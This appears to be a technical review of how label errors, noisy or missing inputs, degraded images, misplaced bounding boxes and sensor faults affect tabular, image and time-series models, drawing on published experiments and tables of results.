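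Random label errors can affect fairness even when they don't depend on group membership. If one group has few true positives, negatives mislabelled as positives quickly outnumber them, so that group's labels lose their signal first. In a table of US colleges, randomly flipping 30% of labels widened a support vector machine's equalised-odds gap between veterans and non-veterans from 0.065 to 0.124. In a table of hospital readmissions, the same flip rate slightly narrowed the gap between racial groups.

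Methods designed for fairness gave limited protection, even though the researchers specified which feature the noise depended on. FairEG, which trains boosted trees under a fairness constraint, lost little AUC under biased noise, but its AUC was already about 24% below CatBoost's before the noise was added. The equalised-odds measure for FairRS, which searches for suitable constraints at random, worsened by more than 300%.

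More complicated error patterns are harder to spot. Jackson and colleagues flipped labels only where two conditions both held, which was 6.5% of the rows in the college table. Raising the noise rate among those rows from 10% to 40% worsened the equalised-odds measure for veterans by more than 200%, although this kind of noise generally changed overall performance little. Flipping labels wherever either condition held affected 69% of the rows in the income table and lowered accuracy by about 4%, which an ordinary test would reveal. Checking one attribute at a time can therefore miss errors that hurt a small group defined by a combination of attributes.

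### Trees against networks

Many practitioners regard trees as more robust to bad data than neural networks. Nevin et al. note that random forests, which average many separately trained trees, and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, either have built-in ways of handling noise or have coped well with it in tests. The benchmark supports this view mainly for models without careful tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With 30% random flips, FT-Transformer's accuracy fell by 0.8% at its best settings but by 2.2% on average over all the settings tried. The average for boosted trees hardly fell.

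Jackson and colleagues compared how FT-Transformer and XGBoost, the boosted-tree model that had held up best, performed under biased noise. At its best settings, FT-Transformer had the higher AUC on 10 of 13 tables, and its AUC fell by a third less on average. But its accuracy varied much more between settings, with a standard deviation of 6.2% against 2.0% for XGBoost, and its average performance fell further.

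This makes the transformer's advantage hard to use in practice. Engineers choose settings by comparing models on a validation set, another set of held-back rows. If its labels have the same bias as the training labels, the wrong settings can score best. Jackson and colleagues suggest that attention helps because it can give less weight to features linked to the errors, but they did not test this.

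Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, examined which rows cause neural networks to fall behind tree-based models in regression. They estimated how much the label varies among rows with similar features, sorted the test rows by that estimate and compared squared errors. On several tables, a plain multilayer perceptron did much worse than XGBoost mainly on the rows with the most variable labels. More recent network designs made their largest improvements on the same rows. These designs include one that converts each number into a list of values before processing it; ModernNCA, which predicts from the labels of similar training rows; and TabM, which imitates an ensemble of several networks.

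Another experiment created uncertainty on purpose by keeping only 50 of the 3,072 pixel values in each CIFAR-10 image and treating them as a table. With all the values, the plain network was more accurate than a version with converted inputs (58.3% against 57.2%). With only 50, the version with converted inputs was more accurate (48.7% against 47.5%).

The comparison does not isolate wrong labels, because its estimate of label noise also counts variation that arises when the columns leave out something important, such as the condition of a house. On real tables, the estimate also comes from a model, although it closely matched the known values on artificial data. Still, the results suggest that the plain multilayer perceptron's difficulty with noisy labels is not a weakness of neural networks in general.

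### Pretrained tabular models

Some recent networks for tables don't train on the user's data. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer pretrained on about 130 million synthetic tables. The user gives it the labelled rows of a new table, known as the context, and the rows to predict. The model makes all the predictions in one pass without adjusting its parameters. Errors in the labelled rows still affect the predictions, but through attention instead of training.

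Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN on two kinds of artificial table with five features each, flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. In one kind, the two classes made up 90% and 10% of the examples, the same design on which linear discriminant analysis fails however many examples it gets. With 30% of the labels flipped and at least 5,000 rows, TabPFN nearly matched the best possible classifier. It also beat the other methods on clean labels, so its robustness did not come with lower accuracy there. On small tables, TabPFN did clearly worse with 40% of the labels flipped than with 30%. The formula for the value of noisy labels helps explain this, because it gives labels a quarter of the value at a 40% flip rate that they have at 30%.

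That experiment included no boosted trees, but Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with them in *TabICLv2*. The TabICLv2 model also learned from synthetic tables. Without tuning, it outperforms heavily tuned CatBoost and XGBoost models on two large benchmarks. To test robustness to label errors, the researchers took six two-class tables on which models reach a very high AUC and replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones. TabICLv2 and a version of TabPFN fine-tuned on real tables tended to lose less performance than the tree-based models, including an ensemble of CatBoost models.

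The test replaced 50% of the labels, which makes only about 25% of them wrong in a two-class table. It covered six tables and added only random errors, so it doesn't show how these models respond to biased errors. Pretraining may partly explain their robustness. The synthetic tables used to pretrain TabICLv2 leave out some of the variables that determine the label, so the model learned from many tables whose labels it could not predict perfectly.

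Errors in the inputs disturb pretrained models in a less obvious way, by shifting their internal representations of the data. In *Out in the Wild*, Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) took 67 real tables and corrupted a fifth of the columns in 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows. They deleted values, multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 to mimic unit mistakes, or swapped categories within a column. They then measured how far the errors moved TabPFN's internal representation of each test row, the list of numbers that the last layer computes for it.

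The representations of corrupted rows shifted considerably even at the 10% rate. Those of clean test rows also shifted if the context contained errors, and more so as the error rate rose. The model can therefore represent the same clean customer differently because other customers' records are wrong. To test whether these shifts mattered, Papastergios and Gounaris trained a simple linear classifier on the representations. Its AUC fell by a few hundredths as errors increased. Swapped categories reduced it the most and missing values the least. The classifier could also distinguish rows with wrongly scaled numbers from clean ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the representations could help engineers find such errors.

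Cleaning the context helped only slightly with corrupted test rows, and contexts of up to 5,000 clean rows worked about as well as larger ones. The experiment measured the quality of the representations, not the accuracy of TabPFN's own predictions, so a shift in the representations does not necessarily mean a wrong prediction.

Some of these models may handle missing values poorly. TabICLv2 replaces each missing value with the column's mean, which hides that it was missing. Qu and colleagues suggest marking missing values or including them in pretraining, but they have not tried either.

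### Artificial errors and real ones

All these injected errors are more orderly than real ones. Mohammed and colleagues removed values completely at random and varied one quality dimension at a time, but gaps in real tables often follow a pattern, and several defects often occur together. Jackson and colleagues flipped labels that probably already contained errors and left the features untouched. Budach and colleagues say they used synthetic errors because common benchmark tables contain few real ones, and these have little effect on performance.

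Table size also limits the conclusions. The version of TabPFN in these studies accepts at most 10,000 labelled rows, so Papastergios and Gounaris sampled from larger tables. Because extra rows compensate only for random flips, results from a few thousand rows probably overstate the harm from random noise in a table with millions of rows, but not the harm from biased noise.

Values already missing from a table can have different effects from values removed in an experiment. Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, pretrained a network on unlabelled rows by hiding some entries and training it to fill them in, then fine-tuned it on a few labelled rows. With 5% of the labels, pretraining beat training from scratch on 7 of 10 tables with almost no missing numbers but on only 1 of 4 tables with more than 1% missing, even though learning to fill in hidden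 entries should prepare a network for missing values.

Four tables are too few to establish that missing values caused the difference. The four also differ from the other ten in other ways, and most of the missing values in one of them come from a single empty column. Mazrouei also chose the 1% threshold after seeing the data. When Mazrouei deleted 30% of the test entries at random, the pretrained networks had an AUC 0.025 higher than networks trained from scratch. Hiding the highest values of each numerical column instead raised the advantage to 0.042. Neither advantage was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 10% of the labels and no added missing values, a random forest scored 0.902 and the pretrained network 0.895, so pretraining did not give the network an advantage over the random forest either.

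Nevin et al. studied missing values, duplicates and outliers already present in census records and holiday-rental listings. About a fifth of the rental rows had missing values and roughly a tenth were duplicates. For the rentals, they tried 98 combinations of common cleaning methods, such as deleting incomplete rows or replacing outliers with the average. They trained models on every cleaned version of the training data, more than 6,000 models in all, and tested each model on every cleaned version of the test data. The models were random forests and boosted trees, so the results may not hold for neural networks.

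The recipe used for the test data could affect R² far more than the recipe used for the training data. Using the same recipe for both did not always give the best score, and changing the test recipe sometimes changed which type of model scored highest. But a higher score does not always mean better predictions. For example, deleting incomplete rows from the test data removes cases that the model would have to handle in use. To estimate how well a model will work, engineers should clean the test data with the same steps that will run on new records.

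## Experiments with wrong labels and degraded images

A network for images often has many more parameters than training pictures, so it has room to store a separate answer for each picture. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how far this goes in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label, so that a network could learn nothing except the separate answers, and trained standard networks on them with the usual settings.

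### Networks that fit random labels

A small version of Inception, a convolutional network from Google, learned random labels for all 50,000 training pictures. It then scored 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Trained on the original labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures but scored 85.8% on the test set. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95% of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs, possibly because two images of pure noise are easier to tell apart than two photographs of dogs.

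Statistical theory had mostly attributed a model's success on new data to limits on what it could fit. If a model is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data must reflect a real pattern. These networks could fit arbitrary labels, and most of them still could with a penalty on large parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* parameters to fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. That is about 103,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data can do so little harm.

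Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, examined whether networks learn real data in the same way as random data. They trained a multilayer perceptron 100 times from random starting points, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the data). With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, examples differed much less in difficulty. The network first learns the patterns that real examples share.

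When Arpit and colleagues randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then dropped as the network fitted the wrong labels. During that drop, they found a steep rise in the share of images for which a change too small for a person to notice flipped the prediction. This suggests that fitting wrong labels takes a far more complex function.

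In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled digits to the MNIST training data for each correctly labelled one. At that ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. Larger networks were more robust. The simplest model, a perceptron without hidden layers, reached only 40% with the noisiest MNIST training labels.

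### Early learning, then memorisation

These results differ partly because the experiments were designed differently. Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so adding noise also left fewer correct labels, and accuracy fell steadily. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

The theory of noisy labels predicts roughly how many correct labels a network needs. Adding *α* random labels for every correct one multiplies the number of labels by 1 + *α* but divides the true class's lead over the other classes by the same factor. Since a label's usefulness is proportional to the square of that lead, *n* correct labels diluted in this way are about as useful as *n*/(1 + *α*) undiluted ones. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one should therefore require about 4.6 times as many correct labels. In the MNIST experiment, the number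 needed for 90% accuracy rose fivefold, from 2,000 to 10,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also reused pictures, so the same picture could appear 101 times with contradictory labels. A network cannot memorise several labels for one picture, so it can only learn the most frequent label, which is the right one. To check whether this made the task too easy, they took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and drew the noisy examples from the rest of MNIST, without repeats. The results were almost identical, although this test could only go up to 23 noisy examples per correct one because MNIST has no more digits.

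A network learns the general pattern in correctly labelled examples before it fits the wrong labels. Each training step averages the adjustments from a small batch of examples. Correctly labelled wolves all push the parameters in a similar direction, while randomly mislabelled wolves push in different directions and largely cancel out, so the network learns what wolves look like. Once it classifies the correctly labelled wolves with confidence, their loss is close to zero and they produce almost no further adjustments. The mislabelled wolves still have a high loss, so they dominate the later steps, and the network begins to fit them one by one. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a similar order mathematically in networks without the non-linear step, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and the weak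 ones that come from noise late in training.

More data helps because it strengthens the shared pattern and delays memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that the time a network needs to fit its training set grows much faster with the set's size when the data contain noise. They also found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, slowed the fitting of random labels without lowering the best accuracy on real data.

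A simpler remedy is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) found that noisy training labels can make the error level off early in training, which can cause an automatic rule to stop too soon. Early stopping also helps less when labels are mostly correct. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not necessarily help on the original CIFAR-10.

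### Double descent

Label noise also changes how test error depends on the size of a network. Test error is traditionally expected to follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling as they capture more real patterns and then rising as they fit accidental patterns in the training data. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gave the name double descent to a different curve, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example.

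Fitting a curve to points on a graph shows why. Suppose ten points lie on a gentle slope, except for one that was entered wrongly. A formula with two adjustable numbers gives a straight line that stays close to the other nine. With ten adjustable numbers, exactly one polynomial passes through all ten points, and it swings wildly to reach the bad one. With a thousand, many curves fit, and a method that selects a smooth one can reach the bad point with only a small local bump. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters used on test images fell as the networks grew.

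More wrong labels raise the peak in test error because they increase variance, which is how much networks trained on different samples differ from one another. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) splits test error into variance and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging many such networks. As networks grow, bias falls steadily, while variance rises and then falls. With clean labels, this hump in the variance is usually too small to show in the total error, but label noise makes it large enough to show. In CIFAR-10 experiments with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that more noise made the peak higher. The peak also moved to larger networks, since fitting wrong labels takes more parameters.

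The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the network's size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that a network can perform worse when the largest number of examples its training procedure can fit is close to the number in the training set. Longer training raises the first number and more data raises the second, so either can bring the two close together. Extra examples can therefore sometimes make a network of fixed size worse.

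Researchers disagree about how much double descent matters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that it also occurs in linear models and that physicists and statisticians knew of it about three decades before 2019. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) argues that the well-known double-descent curve on MNIST may be an artefact, because its second descent begins exactly where the experimenters changed how they initialised the networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak should disappear with early stopping and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. But double descent doesn't always need added noise, since *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10,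 with the original labels.

The second descent doesn't undo the harm from wrong labels either. In the same 2022 experiments, small networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled pictures and reproduced almost none of the wrong labels. The largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label for a mislabelled picture and for slight variations of it.

### Damage in the last layer

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, looked for where in a network this harm arises. Two pictures count as neighbours in a layer if its representations of them are close. To compare two representations, they took each picture's nearest neighbour in one and checked how it ranked among the neighbours in the other. A score near 0 means the neighbours are the same, and one near 1 means the two representations are unrelated.

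In one study, small and large networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. In the largest networks, images had almost the same neighbours in the second-to-last layer whether the labels were clean or moderately noisy, but their neighbours changed in the last layer, whose outputs become the class probabilities. More information was lost between these two layers when more labels were wrong, and networks that lost more information made worse predictions.

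This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that a linear classifier on features learned without labels hardly suffers from label noise. If it also holds for larger networks, retraining only the last layer on a small set of correct labels would repair much of the damage. The evidence so far covers only two simple architectures and random errors. Researchers also disagree about where memorisation takes place. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes the last few layers as a reasonable place to locate it, while *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) looks for it in individual neurons.

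Hidden layers get worse when every label is random. Umar and colleagues took representations from a network trained on random labels and used them to train a classifier on the correct labels. It did worse than a classifier using representations from a network with random, untrained weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that pretraining on random labels sometimes helped a network learn a new set of pictures and sometimes hurt it. The help came from an initial phase in which the network adapted to the pictures' statistics, which don't depend on the labels.

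### Human errors and artificial ones

Nearly all of these experiments used random errors, which differ from the errors people make. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR training pictures, with three workers for each CIFAR-10 picture. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, include both the original labels and the workers' labels. For comparison, Wei and colleagues made artificial labels that confuse the same classes at the same rates, but in pictures picked at random within each class. They then trained the same 34-layer network on each version, with no protection against label noise.

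| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy with human errors | Test accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per picture | about 18% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per picture | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Accuracy with the original labels was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. Artificial errors in 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point, while human errors at the same rate lowered it by more than five. Workers tend to mislabel ambiguous pictures, where the wrong label looks plausible. Their errors resemble one another, so a network can learn them as a pattern instead of storing them one by one. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more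 readily than artificial ones.

The third row overstates the problem, because it includes every mistake that any of three workers made. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, several CIFAR-100 pictures officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers labelled them "man".

On CIFAR-100, human and artificial label errors were almost equally harmful. Workers often confused whole classes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so even an ideal learner that knew only an image's true class would predict the wrong label. The artificial labels contain the same class-level confusion, which may explain why the two kinds of errors had such similar effects.

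Oyen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 how much it matters where label errors fall. In one test, 60% of labels were wrong and all the errors in a class went to the most similar class. This is past the tipping point of 50%, and CleanLab, which removes suspected errors before training, reached only 22% accuracy. It reached 82% when the errors were spread over five similar classes. They also made errors that depended on how close each picture was to other classes. With 40% of labels wrong and two possible wrong classes, this lowered the accuracy of MixUp, which trains on blends of two pictures, from 86% to 78%. With 20% of labels wrong, the difference was about one point or less for every method they tried.

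This effect is much smaller than in CIFAR-10N, probably because Oyen and colleagues used only methods designed to resist noise. Such methods also closed most of the gap between human and artificial errors in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Divide-Mix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled, reached 92.6% accuracy when 40% of the labels contained human errors, and only 0.3 points more when the errors were artificial.

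### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It lacks a convolutional network's sliding filters, so it has to learn from the data that a pattern can occur anywhere in an image. This makes it more flexible but also more dependent on a large training set.

Tests of the transformer's robustness have given conflicting results. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (Han, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 45% of the labels flipped to one particular wrong class, just below the theoretical limit of 50%. The convolutional network reached high test accuracy in the first epochs, then lost it by fitting the wrong labels. The transformer learned more slowly but kept improving and ended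 with higher accuracy.

Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, got a less favourable result with medical images. They flipped up to 90% of the labels on 27,132 chest X-rays with three diagnoses and 100,000 microscope images of nine tissue types. They trained two transformers and ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, from scratch. The networks did about equally well on the X-rays. ResNet18 did better on the tissue images, and its lead over the smaller transformer was statistically significant at noise rates from 50% to 80%. The larger transformer also lost accuracy towards the end of training, as networks do when they memorise wrong labels.

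Khanal and colleagues pretrained the transformers to reconstruct training images with 60% or 75% of the patches hidden. This step uses no labels, so label errors can't affect it. The pretrained transformers were more accurate under label noise on both datasets, most clearly on tissue images with very noisy labels. Pretraining also made transformers work with Co-teaching, which had worked poorly with them before. In Co-teaching, two networks each pick the lowest-loss examples for the other to train on, assuming their labels are correct. Even with pretraining, the larger transformer memorised some wrong labels late in training.

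Khanal and colleagues did not pretrain ResNet18 in the same way as the transformer, so their results don't show that a pretrained transformer beats a pretrained convolutional network. Pretraining did, however, prove able to matter more than the choice of architecture. This fits the finding that wrong labels mainly damage the last layer, because a network that already has good features needs the labels only to connect those features to classes.

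Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned seven ImageNet-pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with label noise rates from 0 to 90%. Larger models were generally more accurate at every noise rate, but not always more robust. The most accurate, a large model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, fell from 94.6% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10 as the noise rate rose from 0 to 50%. The base Swin model, which computes attention within small windows of the image, started at 90.1% but lost only 2.2 points.

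The predicted probabilities deteriorated much more than the choice of class, as expected from theory. Mots'oehli and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. The most accurate model's Brier score rose from 9% to 33% at a noise rate of 50%. Its accuracy was still 72.8% when 90% of the new labels were noisy, but much of that was probably due to the 1,024 correctly labelled pictures with which every run began.

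### Blur, low resolution and misplaced boxes

Blur, heavy compression and low resolution remove detail from an image. ImageNet-C, a common robustness benchmark, distorts only the test images of ImageNet, so it doesn't measure how degraded training images affect a network.

A network trained on blurred pictures can learn only from the detail that remains, which is often enough to tell a ship from a frog but may not be enough to tell two skin conditions apart. It also won't have learned to use the extra detail in sharp test pictures, whereas equally blurred test pictures at least match the training data. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, yet the best transformer in the tests by Mots'oehli and colleagues classified 94.6% of them correctly with ten classes. With 100 finer classes and clean labels, its accuracy was 76.5%, although that task also has fewer pictures per class.

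Poor image quality also causes wrong labels. Wei and colleagues attribute many of the confused classes in CIFAR-100N to low resolution. For example, annotators mixed up about 20% of the snakes and worms.

As with input noise, small changes to the training images can help if they vary from one epoch to the next, whereas blur already in the dataset stays the same. Randomly cropping images during training raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.3%.

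Unusable images reduce accuracy mainly when they replace usable ones. Rolnick and colleagues added images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not drop at any ratio they tried. Real photographs do not look like noise, so what the network learns from these images does not affect its predictions on photographs. Adding CIFAR-100 photographs with random CIFAR-10 labels did about half as much damage as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Arpit and colleagues instead replaced real images with noise, and accuracy fell as the share of replaced images rose.

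An object detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, so its training data can contain misplaced boxes, an error that classification data doesn't have. Goswami (2020), in *Impact of Data Quality on Deep Neural Network Training*, fine-tuned a pretrained detector on photographs of six kinds of animal. The score was mean average precision, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the classes. Goswami tested each version of the detector on correct annotations and on annotations with the same defect as its training data.

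| Defect in the training annotations | Score on correct test annotations | Score on test annotations with the same defect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 | – |
| one labelled object per picture | 83.3 | 53.7 |
| 10% of objects with the wrong class | 80.9 | 44.2 |
| all boxes shifted by 10 pixels down and across | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| all boxes shifted by 20 pixels down and across | 56.8 | 68.1 |

Shifted boxes did the most damage, and the scoring rule helps explain why. A predicted box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. For an object 100 pixels wide and high, a shift of 10 pixels in both directions leaves a ratio of 0.68, but a shift of 20 pixels leaves 0.47. A detector that learned the 20-pixel shift perfectly would have its box marked wrong on such an object every time. For an object 50 pixels wide and high,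 a 10-pixel shift has the same effect. At 20 pixels, the score for cats was still 84.2, but the score for sheep fell to 29.1, possibly because sheep often appear smaller in photographs.

A test set with the same defects as the training data can be misleading, as the last column shows. Detectors trained on shifted boxes score too high on it because they reproduce the shift. Detectors trained with 10% wrong classes score far too low because many of their correct detections are counted as mistakes. Goswami moved every box in the same direction, so the error is biased. Careless annotators miss in different directions, so their errors should partly cancel out, much like random errors in house prices.

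## Experiments with noise, gaps and anomalies in time series

Much of the information in a time series, such as a heart recording, lies in the order of its readings, whereas the rows of a customer table can be shuffled without loss. Most experiments on time series concern forecasting, where a network predicts the next values of a series from recent ones. The targets are later readings from the same sensor, so a faulty sensor corrupts both inputs and targets.

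Training examples for forecasting usually come from a window that slides along the series one step at a time. If a network takes 96 hourly values as input and predicts the next 96, each reading is an input in 96 examples and a target in 96 others. A single wrong reading therefore spoils 192 examples, compared with one row for a wrong entry in a table. Many forecasters also rescale every input window by its own mean and standard deviation. If the readings vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 and a fault turns one of them into 500, the window's standard deviation jumps to about 46, and rescaling shrinks the real ups and downs to about a tenth of their usual size.

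A dead battery or a broken connection leaves a gap of consecutive readings, so the neighbouring values that could help estimate a missing one are missing too.

### Noise added to a known signal

Real series contain an unknown amount of noise. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, avoided this problem by building artificial series from formulas, such as trends and sums of sine waves, and adding random noise of a chosen strength. They measured that strength by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

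SNR = 10 × log₁₀(variance of the signal / variance of the noise).

At 10 decibels the signal has ten times the variance of the noise, at 0 their variances are equal, and at −10 the noise has ten times the variance of the signal.

The researchers knew the clean signal, so they could score each forecast against both the noisy future readings (observed error) and the clean values beneath them (true error). The noise in future readings is unpredictable, so the observed error is roughly the true error plus the variance of the noise. The table gives mean squared errors over the next 96 steps for six of the 15 trained models in the results (Tan and colleagues give the number as 12).

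| Model | Type | No noise | 10 dB, observed | 10 dB, true | −10 dB, observed | −10 dB, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | convolutional | <0.001 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 1.033 | 0.025 |
| PaiFilter | perceptron with frequency filter | <0.001 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 1.038 | 0.030 |
| iTransformer | transformer | <0.001 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 1.051 | 0.043 |
| PatchTST | transformer | 0.005 | 0.139 | 0.013 | 1.086 | 0.082 |
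| Autoformer | transformer | 0.185 | 0.340 | 0.215 | 1.070 | 0.065 |
| N-HiTS | perceptron | <0.001 | 0.354 | 0.197 | 2.199 | 1.222 |
| best possible | – | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 1.005 | 0 |

At the heaviest noise level, every model in the table except N-HiTS has nearly the same observed error, because unpredictable noise makes up almost all of that error. PatchTST's error against the true signal, however, is more than three times TimesNet's. With real data, engineers can measure only the observed error, so they can easily miss which model has learned the signal.

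The scores are consistent with each noisy series having been rescaled to a variance of about 1, which shrinks the signal as the noise grows. That would explain why Autoformer's true error seems to fall in heavy noise. At −10 decibels, the clean signal would have a variance of about 0.09, and always predicting its average would give an error of about the same size. PatchTST's error of 0.082 is only slightly lower, while TimesNet recovers most of the signal.

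Tan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that transformers suffer most as noise increases. iTransformer stays fairly close to the leaders, Autoformer does badly even without noise, and the worst model by far, N-HiTS, is not a transformer. N-HiTS also did worst on a series of pure noise, where the best strategy is to predict the average. Its error there was 1.69, compared with 0.99 for predicting the average, so it must have fitted random patterns in the training data.

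The most robust models all work with the frequencies in a series. TimesNet finds the strongest cycles and rearranges the series around them, and PaiFilter learns which frequencies to keep. A regular signal is concentrated in a few frequencies, while random noise spreads over all of them, so a model that keeps only the strong frequencies discards most of the noise. This advantage may be smaller on real series, whose patterns are less regular than a sum of sine waves.

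The benchmark also includes anomalies, meaning isolated outliers in 0.5% to 10% of the readings and short bursts of disturbed values. N-BEATS, which stacks small perceptrons, and TimeKAN, which splits a series by frequency, lost almost no accuracy. TimeMixer's error rose by 5% and TSMixer's by 342%, although all four use fairly simple networks. These percentages are relative to each model's error on clean data, which can be close to zero on such simple signals, so a small absolute increase can produce a large percentage.

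### Noise that drifts

Random noise averages out over neighbouring readings, but the error from a drifting sensor doesn't, because its readings stay too high or too low for long stretches. Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025) compared five kinds of noise in *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, using artificial datasets of 800 related series, each covering four years of hourly readings. They trained four models on the noisy series and scored the models' 96-hour forecasts against the clean signal, with nine runs per setting.

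Brownian noise did the most damage when noise and signal were equally strong. It is the running total of many small random errors, so it drifts slowly and looks much like a real trend. A network that sees a window of 96 readings has little basis for telling the two apart. These errors resemble biased labels in a table, since neighbouring readings are all wrong in the same direction.

Errors fell sharply for every noise type when the signal was ten to a hundred times as strong as the noise. The ranking of the models depended on the noise. S-Mamba, which processes the related series one after another in both directions and keeps a compressed summary of them, was the most accurate overall but was sensitive to noise that grows with the trend. iTransformer was sensitive to noise that rises and falls with the season. Janssen and colleagues trained each model for only five passes through the data,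 which leaves little time for the memorisation that image networks show late in training.

Both benchmarks add noise to the test inputs as well as the training series, so their scores reflect the harm from training on noisy data and from using it to make forecasts.

### Outliers and gaps in network traffic

Babai, Babai and Okamura (2026), in *Which Deep Learner?*, studied the same questions with real measurements. They recorded or collected traffic volumes from four computer networks and derived 11 datasets, with readings at intervals from five minutes to one day. They first removed outliers and filled gaps to get a clean baseline for 12 neural networks and three simple statistical methods. Then they put back one defect at a time and retrained the models.

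The outlier experiments used four of the datasets and skipped the step that replaces any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. On datasets where outliers made up more than 0.3% of readings, the error of the neural networks rose by 3.5% on average. It rose by only 1.75% for DLinear, which applies one linear layer to the trend and another to the seasonal pattern, and TiDE, a perceptron with a direct linear path. It rose by 7.5% for TFT, a much more complex model. DLinear also had the best average score on clean data.

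An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time and updates an internal summary of what it has read. It performed slightly better on two datasets when the outliers stayed in. Babai and colleagues suggest that some of the outliers carried useful information. A spike in traffic can be a real surge in demand, and a rule based on standard deviations can't distinguish it from a recording fault.

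Gaps mattered more than outliers, and the length of each gap mattered more than the total share of missing readings. The researchers replaced between 17% and 31% of the readings with zeros, either in gaps of up to a day or in gaps of a week. With similar shares of readings missing, the short gaps raised errors about 20 times as much as the long ones in five-minute data, and about 10 times as much at scales of 10 to 15 minutes. Recurrent networks lost 76% on average, compared with 17% for DLinear and TiDE.

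The number of affected training examples helps explain this. In the five-minute data, each example covers 108 readings, 96 as input and 12 as target. The table compares a week of missing readings in one piece with the same amount split into several well-separated pieces.

| The same week of missing readings | Examples that mix real readings with zeros |
|---|---|
| one gap of a week | 214 |
| seven gaps of a day | 1,498 |
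| 168 gaps of an hour | 19,992 |

Each example that mixes real traffic with zeros contains a sudden fall to zero or a sudden jump back. Most examples inside a week-long gap contain only zeros, which are easy to predict from the zeros before them. If the test data contained the same kind of gaps, this would also have made the scores for long gaps look better than the forecasts of real traffic were.

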